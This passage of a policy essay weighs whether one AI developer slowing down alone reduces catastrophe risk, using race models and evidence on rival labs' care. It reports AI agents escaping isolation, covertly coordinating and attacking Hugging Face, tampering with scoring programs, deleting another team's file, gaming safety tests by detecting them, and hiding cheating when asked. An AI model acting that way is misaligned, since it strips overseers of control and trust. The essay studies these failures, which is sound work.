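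A delay is also a stronger signal when the developer loses more by it. Häggström thinks that anyone on course to destroy the world should stop unconditionally, and he faults Amodei for recommending that the law require waits of 60 to 90 days while voluntarily adopting only 14. Outsiders may read the shorter wait as a sign that Anthropic does not regard the danger as urgent. The jump in Anthropic's share price suggests that investors may reward a delay. That would make a delay easier for rivals to copy, but weaker evidence that the company believes its own warnings.

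During a long pause, the company could lose some of the influence it was trying to use. CA23 describes commercial success as extremely useful for influencing policy and says that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. Amodei believes that the "race to the top" works best for the company in front, although he concedes in a footnote that it still works to some extent for others. Mowshowitz focuses on that concession. If a company in second place can still raise its competitors' standards, Anthropic has less reason to race for first, and it would still have some influence if it lost the lead by pausing.

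## What do models of the race say rivals would do?

The few slowdowns so far were too short to show how rivals would respond to a long one, so most of what researchers can say about this comes from game theory. In a game-theoretic model, each competitor has a goal and some choices. Researchers look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no competitor would gain by changing only its own. They can use such a model to work out which features of a race would lead a rival to speed up, carry on or slow down, but not to predict what OpenAI or DeepSeek will do.

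### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an early and influential paper, models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between zero and some maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between zero and one. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, the result is a disaster that is equally bad for every team.

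The teams also differ from a single careful developer in how they feel about losing, which their enmity measures. A team with an enmity of zero doesn't mind who succeeds, while a team with an enmity of one considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader can choose a safety level as high as its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of one. If it were any more careful, the team in second place would gain by cutting its own precautions until it won. With an enmity of one, a lead of 0.6 allows a safety level of 0.6 and leaves a 40% risk of disaster, while a lead of 0.2 leaves an 80% risk. This supports Decker's view that a lead makes room for precautions, and it means that a leader can slow down alone without being overtaken, but only by as much as its lead allows.

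The table applies the model's formulas to a race in which enmity is one and μ is two.

| What each team knows | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more risk, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many others.

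Knowing how capable the teams are also makes the race more dangerous, because a team that finds a rival close behind drops its precautions. Armstrong and colleagues find that the race is always safest when nobody knows anyone's capability. If that is right, publishing how close the competitors are could do harm.

That finding depends partly on their assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck, so a state with a lower score sometimes wins. In their model, the race is safer when states know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own, unless a small lead is almost enough to win. States compete less when they learn that one is far ahead, and this outweighs the added danger when they learn that they are level.

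A state can also race against a rival that is making little progress. Emery-Xu and colleagues recall that fear of a German atomic bomb drove the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build one. They add that Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

### Why companies race when they expect to lose by it

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. If the same total resources are split among more firms, they put more of them into speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises. Above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though each expects the arrival of advanced AI to leave it worse off.

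In a model Dziuda explained to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), competitors respond to a credible slowdown by slowing too, so committing to one can leave every firm better off. But while others are racing, a firm may as well try to win, because a catastrophe would hit it whether or not it had taken part. A company can therefore believe its own warnings about AI and still build it.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic about the incentives. In an ordinary investment race, a company facing a costly mistake has a reason to wait, because it would pay for the mistake itself. According to the paper, an AI catastrophe gives developers no such reason, because it would harm the winner and loser equally. Since a developer would suffer the same loss whether it led or followed, the loss doesn't affect its choice, and developers deploy early however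 large the catastrophe would be.

This reasoning is persuasive if somebody else will deploy equally dangerous AI regardless. But if one developer's restraint makes a catastrophe less likely, the expected loss no longer cancels out when the developer compares deploying with holding back.

### Three companies and a prize

Gan's model of competing companies quantifies these incentives. It covers the same stretch of AI progress as his model of a leading country and a follower, up to AI that surpasses human scientists. Each of three equal companies chooses a fixed share of its compute for capability research, devotes 5% to safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers. Safety knowledge builds up each month, so a slower company reaches each level of capability better prepared.

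A catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all three. If there is no catastrophe, every company keeps an equal stake, and one of them also wins a commercial prize worth three times that stake. A company that arrives a year ahead of two rivals that arrive together wins the prize 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three arrive together.

Gan then works out how much danger a month of delay must remove before a company will accept it. He calls this amount the hurdle. The calculation has three steps:

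1. **Waiting.** A month's delay postpones the company's reward, which costs it 0.25% of the reward's value.
2. **The contest.** The delay also lowers the company's chance of winning the prize, which costs it another 2.5%. The total cost is 2.75%.
3. **The hazard externality.** The danger from a company's speed threatens three equal stakes, but the company counts only its own. It therefore demands three times as much safety in return for the delay, or 8.25%, which Gan rounds to 8.3%.

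These percentages are cumulative hazards, which are not quite the same as probabilities. A hazard of 1% a month adds up to 12% over a year, but the chance of a catastrophe in that year is about 11%.

If a common rule sets the same research share for all three companies, they arrive together and none loses its chance of the prize. The rule also reflects the danger to all three stakes. The only remaining loss comes from waiting, so the hurdle falls to 0.25% a month, about one thirty-third of the racing hurdle.

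| Situation | Compute for capability research | Time taken | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three companies compete, but speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two companies race | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
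| Four or five companies race | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

Research continues in the model even at a 0.06% share of compute, because compute doubles every six months. After 69 months each company has about 2,900 times as much as it started with, so 0.06% of that is more than its entire original supply.

The figures for three racing companies are inputs to the model. The 18 months and the 75% again come from the AI Futures Project. Gan assumed a research share of 50% and adjusted the contest until racing companies would choose that share. The model therefore isn't evidence that real companies are racing this hard. It shows how strong the incentives would have to be if they were, and what would happen if those incentives changed.

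Competition for the prize and companies' failure to count all the danger from their own research reinforce each other. If speed did not affect the prize, the risk would fall to 12%. If each company counted all the danger from its own research but still competed for the prize, the risk would fall to 33%. Better safety work alone achieves less, because the companies respond by going faster. When all companies use 25% of their compute for safety instead of 5%, they raise their research share to 75%, and the risk is still 53.6%. Gan therefore expects that the voluntary audits in the White House Accord of September 2026 will not slow the race.

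### What one company's restraint achieves

In Gan's model, if one company adopts the 0.06% share and its rivals remain free to choose, the rivals cut their own research from 50% to 35% of compute, and the total risk falls from 75% to 57%. That drop is 27% of the reduction that a common rule would bring. A milder limit on one company reduces the risk by less, but by a similar fraction of what the same limit would achieve if it bound everyone.

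| Restrained company's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk if one company slows | Risk if all adopt the same share | Fraction of the joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

Most of the reduction in risk comes from the restrained company's own restraint. Gan's formulas give a risk of about 61% if the rivals stay at 50%, so the rivals' slowdown removes only about four more percentage points. They slow down because each now has an almost even chance of winning the prize, and so has more to lose in a catastrophe. Their hurdle falls from 8.3% to about 7.5% a month.

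The restrained company takes 69 months to finish, while its rivals take about 20, and its chance of winning the prize falls from 33% to roughly 1%. By Gan's payoff formula, its expected value drops by about a fifth, even though a catastrophe is less likely. Each rival's expected value roughly doubles. Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge to slow down would not hold, because each company would gain by speeding up again.

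Gan tests whether rivals would cancel out one company's restraint, and the result counts against Kaplan's claim that stopping alone would help no one. It does not settle whether stopping alone could do harm, because the three companies in the model are equally safe. Testing the fear of careless rivals would require a model in which they are more dangerous than the company that slows down.

The same formulas suggest that if one company slowed to 0.06% and both rivals responded by raising their research to the maximum of 95%, the risk would be about 68%, still lower than when all three race. For the slowdown to raise the total risk, the rivals' work would have to be more than twice as dangerous as the careful company's. If the rivals kept their speed, their carelessness alone could not make the slowdown harmful, because it would raise the total risk equally whether or not the careful company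 slowed down.

That conclusion depends on counting the danger from every company, as Gan does. The simple break-even condition includes only the danger from the first company to arrive. People may disagree about slowing down alone because they disagree about which of these assumptions is closer to the truth.

### When rivals speed up

When one company slows down, its rivals have a reason to slow down too and a reason to speed up. Each rival becomes more likely to win the prize, so it has more to lose in a catastrophe. But because one competitor is weaker, a little extra speed also raises a rival's chance of winning by more than before.

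Rivals slow down if the prize is large compared with the stake that every company keeps anyway, because the fear of losing the prize dominates, and they speed up if it is small. For small changes in a level race among N companies, Gan puts the dividing line at a prize worth N(N − 2) times that stake. With two companies this is zero, so a rival always slows down. With three companies it is three, which is the prize that Gan assumes, so a slight slowdown by one company would draw almost no response. With four, the prize would have to be worth more than eight stakes for rivals to slow down.

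A bigger slowdown can have a different effect from a slight one. Gan's formulas imply that if one of three companies almost stopped, its rivals would speed up only if the prize were worth less than the stake. Nobody has measured either value for a real AI company. In this model, rivals would be less likely to speed up in a market where the leading company takes nearly everything, but a larger prize also makes every company race harder to begin with.

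Gan's results also depend on how dangerous racing is. When he lowers the assumed catastrophe risk from racing to 25%, a common rule cuts it to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. The racing hurdle falls to 1.7% a month, still about seven times the hurdle under the common rule. Gan does not calculate the risk in this case if only one company holds back, but his formula would give about 18.5% if its rivals kept their speed.

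At this lower level of danger, the contest accounts for less of the harm from racing, and the hazard externality accounts for more. Gan calculates the contest's share by removing the contest before and after the externality and averaging the two results. That share is 65% when racing carries a 75% risk and 44% when it carries a 25% risk. Making the market less of a race for first place would therefore help in both cases, but it would leave a larger share of the harm in place if AI were less dangerous.

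### If every company published its findings

Gan finds that if all companies published their capability findings at once, they would slow to the coordinated pace without a common rule. No company could get ahead, so moving faster would no longer improve its chance of winning the prize. Each company's research would also advance everyone's models together, so the company would bear all the danger it added instead of a third.

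Gan's idea is to publish findings from capability research, rather than a finished model's weights after months of private work. Companies that published late would regain a head start, and keeping some research private would give them a reason to hurry again. Gan's model leaves out the fact that foreign rivals could also read the published findings, which is the main reason many American politicians would reject the idea. He also takes the catastrophe to be AI acting against its developers' intentions, so the result does not account for criminals who might use the published methods.

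### Two companies that watch each other

In Gan's model, companies choose one research share and keep it. The two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* can pause, pace or race at any moment, and can respond to what the other does. A safety threshold, which might represent the state of alignment research, rises at a constant speed. There is no danger as long as neither firm's capability exceeds the threshold. Once the more capable firm passes it, a disaster can strike at any time and would end both firms' profits.

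The outcome depends on four quantities:

- **λ**, the hazard from racing past the threshold, expressed as an equivalent constant rate
- **g**, the speed at which the threshold rises, as a fraction of the firms' top speed
- **α**, the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability
- **β**, the rate at which its profit shrinks as its rival's capability grows, which is smaller than α

| Hazard | What the firms do in equilibrium |
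|---|---|
| λ below (1 − g)(α − β) | They race, and permanent pacing cannot last |
| λ between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α | They may either race or pace |
| λ above (1 − g)α | Pacing is an equilibrium, and racing whatever happens is not |

The lower limit is the extra profit growth that each firm gets when both race instead of pacing. Each firm gains from its own progress, but its rival's progress cancels part of that gain. If the hazard is below this limit, racing is worth the risk to both. The upper limit is the profit growth a firm gives up by slowing down alone. It is higher because the rival's progress continues. Above this limit, a firm gains by pacing for a short time even if its rival never slows down. If α is two, β is one and the threshold rises at half of top speed, the limits are 0.5 and 1.

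In the middle range, a leader's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do after catching up. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, the hazard is 0.9 and the leader is slightly ahead. The leader slows to the speed of the threshold, and the follower races until they are level. If the follower then slows down too, both stay safe for good. If the follower keeps racing and the leader has to resume racing, the leader ends up with 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it had never slowed down.

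This failed slowdown resembles Irving's limited pause when nobody follows. In the example, the leader loses only about 1.5% of its value, but it also loses its lead. A public commitment to pace might be worth that loss if it changed what the firms expected of each other, since both would prefer to pace.

Waiting too long makes restraint harder. If capabilities are already far above the safety threshold, even a leader whose rival would cooperate prefers to keep racing, because it would have to pause for a long time and its existing models would remain dangerous throughout. Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain. A greater hazard also does, in contrast to the reasoning in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. The size of a catastrophe still affects the decisions of Fudenberg and Koh's firms because they can reduce the danger by holding back together.

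### When companies hide their capabilities

Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that hide new models for a fixed period before release. A firm that secretly races can then build a lead before its rival finds out. If safety advances at half of top speed and the firm can hide its progress for six months, it gains a lead of three months of full-speed work.

The firms cannot sustain pacing when the hazard is low, but when it is high they can sustain it however long the models stay hidden. In the middle range, they can sustain it only if the hidden period is short enough. A firm may therefore benefit from letting an outside evaluator such as METR report its internal progress, which would reassure rivals that they are not falling behind a secret programme.

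Armstrong and colleagues reach nearly the opposite view of transparency because the teams in their model choose once and cannot respond to each other. Those teams can use information about a close rival only to decide how many corners to cut. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can use the same information to reward a rival's restraint by pacing and respond to cheating by racing. Transparency looks more useful for a slowdown that companies can monitor and adjust than for a race in which each company has already settled its plans.

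### What the models assume and leave out

None of these models includes a rival that is reckless by nature. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams become careless because of their position in the race, and Gan's companies are equally safe at the same speed. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends on how far the most capable firm is above the threshold, whichever firm that is. In Gan's separate model of leader and follower countries, however, the follower has weaker safety research, and some rules that slow only the leader then raise the world's risk.

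The models also understate what a slowing company could do with the extra time. Fudenberg and Koh's safety threshold rises at the same speed whether the firms pause or race. In Gan's main results, a company that cuts capability research uses the freed compute to serve customers, whereas Anthropic has moved staff into safety during its delay. If extra safety work made the company's AI safer, slowing down would reduce the danger more than Gan's results suggest. But companies in Gan's model would have no reason to slow down if safety research taught them nothing.

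Gan leaves out the revenue that a company earns from customers during the race, which might make slowing down less of a disadvantage or, if customers left, more of one. He also assumes that each company's compute grows at the same rate whatever happens, and he leaves out leakage, which could let rivals finish sooner even if they devoted a smaller share of their compute to capabilities.

The length of the race also affects the results. When Gan shortens the full-speed period to 12 months but keeps the contest the same, racing companies raise their research share from 50% to the 95% maximum. Each month spent at a stage is then more dangerous, so companies have more reason to get through the stages quickly. When he lengthens the period to 36 months, they lower the share to 33%.

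Hostility can change a follower's behaviour in ways the company models don't capture. *Safety Not Guaranteed* analyses states deciding whether to use a risky technology before they know how to make it safe. A follower that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, waits until it has caught up with the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in this model a wider gap lowers the risk when hostility is low but raises it when hostility is high. If the leader slowed down, the gap would narrow, making a moderately hostile follower more dangerous but perhaps giving a very hostile one less reason to use the technology before it is safe.

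## Are the rivals less careful?

Most models of the race treat the competitors as equally safe, but the argument against slowing down alone assumes that rivals are less careful. Nobody can directly observe how likely a developer is to cause a catastrophe. Outsiders can see what developers promise, how they test their AI systems, how those systems behave and what goes wrong, but all of this evidence can mislead.

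### How to measure care

Published safety policies are the easiest evidence to compare, but they only state what companies intend to do. For more than two years, Anthropic's policy included a promise to pause, which the company then withdrew. A company that publishes nothing may still take precautions, though outsiders have little reason to assume it does.

Testing before release is closer to what developers actually do, but they choose the outside testers and sometimes pay them. Openness can also count against a company. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) criticised OpenAI for completing outside tests only after its staff had been using a model widely. They knew this because OpenAI had disclosed how its outside tests related to internal use, which no other company did.

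Independent tests give every developer's models the same tasks, but models increasingly detect when they are being tested, and a model that behaves well for that reason may behave worse in real work. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that within a few months Chinese models had gone from almost never detecting tests to detecting them nearly as often as American models. If American models still detect tests slightly more often, the tests may overstate their good behavior more than that of Chinese models.

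A developer that trains its models carefully can still have them stolen, but security is what outsiders know least about. Companies rarely disclose what they spend on protecting model weights, so the Future of Life Institute could not assess that spending.

Incidents are the most concrete evidence, but a company can report only those it detects. Suppose a careful company's agents break their rules 10 times in a year, and the company detects and reports eight of these incidents. A careless company has 30 incidents, detects five and reports two. The careless company has three times as many incidents but a quarter as many reports.

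### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, has rated AI developers since 2024. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators. Each expert decided how much weight to give the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades. The table leaves out two areas, governance and information sharing, but the overall scores include them.

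| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety policies | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B− | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C− | D− | F |
| Z.ai (China) | D− (0.88) | F | D− | C− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | D− (0.87) | F | D− | C− | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D− | D | F | F |
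| DeepSeek (China) | F (0.47) | F | F | D− | F |
| Mistral (France) | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F |

Anthropic scores only about one grade step above OpenAI, on a scale where a B− is worth 2.7 and a C+ 2.3. The institute keeps the individual experts' grades confidential, so readers cannot tell whether a slightly different panel would have reversed the order. The gap between Anthropic and xAI is two points, which is much harder to explain by the choice of experts.

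The grades differ least in existential safety, the area most relevant to losing control of AI. Reviewers found that even the top three companies had "no explicit safety strategy". Those companies did better than the rest because they had done more research on the problem and supported outside researchers more. Someone who worries most about losing control of AI therefore has less reason to prefer one developer over another than the overall grades suggest.

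A company could also raise its overall grade without making its models any safer, because the indicators for information sharing include completing the institute's own survey and endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence. The experts had no evidence from after 3 June, so the grades do not reflect the agent escapes that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that summer.

The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), this showed that the voluntary safety system was eroding before governments had built a durable replacement. One reviewer objected that developers no longer have to apply their own rules strictly when competitors don't apply similar ones. A company that believes its rivals are careless can therefore become less careful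 itself, which gives those rivals the same excuse.

### How the models behave

Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026. The tracker includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, such as by tampering with the program that scores their work or crossing a boundary they should respect. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios, repeating each version five times. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the results.

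| Model | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide. Claude Opus 5.5's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the test cannot reliably distinguish OpenAI's best models from Anthropic's, though it does distinguish both from Grok. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, but it also sells private ones to AI developers.

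The results vary almost as much within companies as between them. Claude Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as Claude Opus 5.5, and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated nearly eight times as often as the best Gemini 4 model. How often one model cheats is therefore a weak predictor of how often the company's next model will.

The ranking also depends on the hazard. Google's newest models were among the strongest in Gray Swan's test of hidden instructions, which an attacker plants in material that an agent reads. But a good score only means that a model did well compared with others. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when Britain's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on hacking tasks in July, all five cheated and most did not admit it when asked.

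The research nonprofit FAR.AI tested models' safeguards against misuse by working out how much an attacker would have to spend to make each model reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests, while those on xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be defeated for under $300.

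Google is hard to classify as either careful or careless. Its written policies get almost the same grade as OpenAI's, but its models have done much worse in some independent tests. By November its safeguards looked better. In Gray Swan's tests, a single attempt got past Gemini 4 Neon's safeguards about 6% of the time for both chemical and biological weapons. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the rates were 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons.

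### xAI and Meta

The evidence of carelessness is most consistent for xAI. The company has published a safety policy with some useful thresholds, but the Future of Life Institute found no procedure that connects crossing a threshold to a decision about release, and no evidence of a meaningful safety team. Reviewers cited reports that people had used Grok to mass-produce child sexual abuse material and to undress people in photographs. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the institute's ranking, and for the first time it did not return the institute's survey.

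Two independent tests point the same way. In one, attackers easily got past Grok 4.5's safeguards, and in the other, Grok 4.7 cheated in half its runs. An earlier comparison, *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, found that the risk of losing control of Grok models rose sharply over a year, while the risk for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models stayed low. Evidence from policies, harms, safeguards and behaviour rarely agrees this well for any developer.

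Meta has risen from sixth place to fourth. Its newer safety policy describes possible dangers in more detail, and Meta pays outsiders who find flaws that could contribute to a catastrophe. But the policy covers chemical and biological risks poorly, doesn't disclose its thresholds and gives the board no power over releases. Reviewers also criticised Meta for enforcing an agreement that stops a former employee from disparaging it, and for its record on children's safety, over which a jury found against it for $375 million. That record is a reason to doubt Meta's priorities, but it is weak evidence of how Meta would handle an AI that tried to escape.

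### Chinese developers

None of the three Chinese companies in the index has published a full safety policy like those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, and the French company Mistral both promised to produce one when they signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit, but neither has published one. The Future of Life Institute attributes the grades of Z.ai and Alibaba mainly to Chinese regulation, and one reviewer called their deference to the government on extreme risks "complete passivity".

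Reviewers still found some care at Z.ai and Alibaba. Z.ai was more open than other Chinese developers, had some means of responding to incidents and had taken steps against dangers from models that only its staff use. Alibaba disclosed more than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave, and reviewers judged that it had dealt properly with an agent that acted without permission. Both companies scored better on current harms than Meta or xAI.

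China's binding rules are stricter than American ones in some respects, but they have a different purpose. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, require AI services to uphold "core socialist values". A company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before offering the public a service that could shape opinion or mobilise people. The measures exempt developers that do not serve the public in mainland China, so they do not cover a model that a company uses only for its own research, the setting in which OpenAI's agents escaped.

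Graham Webster of Stanford University says China's rules target political content and social stability more than catastrophic misuse in hacking or biology, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A Chinese developer can obey them and still release a model that helps design a pathogen. The rules do show that Beijing can make its companies test models before release, so it could add tests for catastrophic risks fairly quickly if it chose to.

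Some Chinese researchers already study those risks. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a technical report from Shanghai AI Laboratory, tests models for deception, manipulation, hacking and uncontrolled AI research. It found that a model can become dishonest across many subjects when only 1% to 5% of its data is contaminated. Companies such as Moonshot may not act on such findings.

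The rivals' models differ most from American ones in how they respond to misuse. The nonprofit SaferAI gave potentially harmful hacking and biology tasks to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai. The Next Web reported that GLM-5.2 refused none of them, whereas Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind the American models in its ability to do such tasks, and Z.ai published no safety policy for it.

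Part of this contrast comes from publishing weights, which American companies also do. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot fix or recall it. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) lists the American company Nvidia with Z.ai and Moonshot among the developers whose open models cheated most in Gray Swan's test. An Nvidia model was also the easiest of 24 to break in a contest Gray Swan ran in November. Attackers succeeded in 11.4% of attempts against it, compared with 0.3% for the most resistant model, from OpenAI.

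Moonshot has shown that an open-weight developer can accept lower performance for the sake of safety. When it released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it said it had removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training to limit misuse, and that this had lowered the model's test scores somewhat.

The method suits open-weight models better than refusal training does. Users can train away refusals, but to restore missing knowledge they have to find the material and train the model on it. But anyone who downloads the model can use whatever hacking ability remains, with no one monitoring for misuse.

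### Accidents at the careful companies

The most serious known failures of control in 2026 happened at the two highest-rated companies. In July, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been working in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and some attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic's agents also escaped internal testing and broke into companies (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*). Amodei described the incidents at Anthropic and elsewhere in the industry as similar to OpenAI's but less severe. In August, a British safety evaluation found that agents built on both companies' models had taken unauthorised actions online (Stokel-Walker, *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*).

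These failures do not show that OpenAI and Anthropic are less careful than xAI or Z.ai. An agent needs considerable skill to break out of a test environment, and these companies had some of the most skilled agents. A less capable model might not break out even under much weaker precautions. A fair comparison would require equally capable models from the rivals, which may not exist yet.

The two companies also let outsiders learn a good deal about the attack. OpenAI admitted two researchers from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research, who worked on its premises for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that, apart from exceptions it marks, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions. But Hugging Face was the first to announce the attack, on 16 July, and OpenAI confirmed its part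 five days later. If the agents had attacked a less watchful company, the public might have heard much later or not at all.

Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* that members of Congress demanded urgent action. According to *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, both developers later paused the parts of their development process that they could not trust, though neither stopped altogether. A careless company might not have paused. Hugging Face had used Z.ai's GLM-5.2, an open model with poor safeguards, to help defend itself and contain the damage from a careful company's agents.

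The incidents matter to the argument against slowing down because they raise the estimate of the careful developer's own risk. In the first worked example, slowing down added 3 percentage points of risk through a rival whose risk was 30%. If the careful developer's risk at full speed were 25% instead of 20%, slowing down would add only 1.5 points. Someone could reply that if the best companies cannot contain their agents, the others are even less likely to, so both estimates should rise. The difference between them might then stay the same, but it would be unsafe for either company to lead.

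### How large is the difference?

The two companies with the best records, Anthropic and OpenAI, are each other's closest competitors. Anthropic does better in the index, and OpenAI does better in the cheating test. Both companies' safeguards held in FAR.AI's test, and agents escaped from both. This evidence gives neither company a strong reason to think that the world would be much less safe if the other took the lead. Google appears somewhat less careful than these two, and Meta is probably less careful still, though few independent tests cover Meta's models. xAI appears much less careful.

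When there are several rivals, the risk that slowing down adds is the sum of each rival's contribution. A rival's contribution is the extra chance that it arrives first, multiplied by the difference between its risk and the careful developer's. Suppose the developer in the worked example has three rivals, and slowing down again raises their combined chance of arriving first by 30 percentage points. The careful developer's risk is still 20%, and the other figures are illustrative.

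| Rival | Extra chance of arriving first | Risk if it does | Risk added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just as careful | 20 points | 20% | 0 |
| Slightly less careful | 8 points | 25% | 0.4 points |
| Reckless | 2 points | 60% | 0.8 points |

The total is 1.2 points, less than half of the 2.5 points that slowing down removes in that example. If the reckless company gained all 30 points, the total would be 12. A reckless company therefore makes a slowdown harmful only if it is among those likely to take the lead. In 2026, xAI came close to the frontier without reaching it.

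If one law slowed every American company, Chinese developers would gain most of the extra chance of building frontier AI first, so their level of care would matter far more than if a single company slowed down. The tests of GLM-5.2 suggest a large gap between Chinese and American developers in preventing misuse, but the evidence on loss of control is much thinner. Chinese open models cheat more than the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but at least one Google model and one xAI model cheat even more. A separate danger is that a hostile government might deliberately use a model it controlled to do harm.

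Whether rivals are less careful also matters most if alignment is hard but solvable in time, because extra months of testing and a willingness to stop could then decide the outcome. If alignment turns out to be easy, even a hurried leader will probably manage it, since no company wants to lose control of its own AI. If it is too hard for anyone to solve in time, an Anthropic model will escape as surely as an xAI one.

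### Would it last if a rival took the lead?

A company that is behind may be careless partly because it is behind. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams cut corners on safety because a rival is close, and Decker argues that companies can take precautions only while they have a lead. A company such as Meta might therefore be more careful if it were leading. It could also improve its safeguards with little effort, because the minimum standard that FAR.AI has proposed consists entirely of defences other developers already use.

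The law gives some protection no matter which company leads. The Future of Life Institute linked the fuller safety policies at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI to approaching legal deadlines in America and Europe. Such requirements would still apply to xAI if it took the lead, although a company can publish a detailed policy without following it.

xAI's record is a reason to doubt that a less careful company would become careful if it took the lead. Its models came close to the best American ones in August 2026, but Grok 4.7 still did far worse than its competitors' newest models in Gray Swan's cheating test that December. Catching up was evidently not enough to make the company careful, and a narrow lead would leave it under nearly the same competitive pressure.

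Chinese developers might change more if they took the lead. They have published their models' weights while they were behind, which helped them win users from better closed models. A leading company that published its weights would let its competitors catch up, so a Chinese leader would have a commercial reason to keep its best model closed. It could then maintain its own safeguards and withdraw a dangerous model, as American companies can. But foreign testers could no longer download the model to see how it behaves, and if the company used it only internally, China's rules for public services wouldn't apply.

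## What did DeepSeek's 2025 releases show?

The argument against slowing down alone depends on a less careful company coming close enough to the leaders to overtake them. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company outside the leading group, came close with a model that anyone could download. Liang Wenfeng, who also runs the hedge fund High-Flyer, had founded it less than two years earlier. The episode shows how a follower approached the frontier, what safeguards it had and what happened afterwards, but it can't show the effect of a leader slowing down, because no American leader was doing so at the time.

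### The models

DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose model, on 26 December 2024. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI had previewed its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 and released the full version in December, but had not published how it trained o1.

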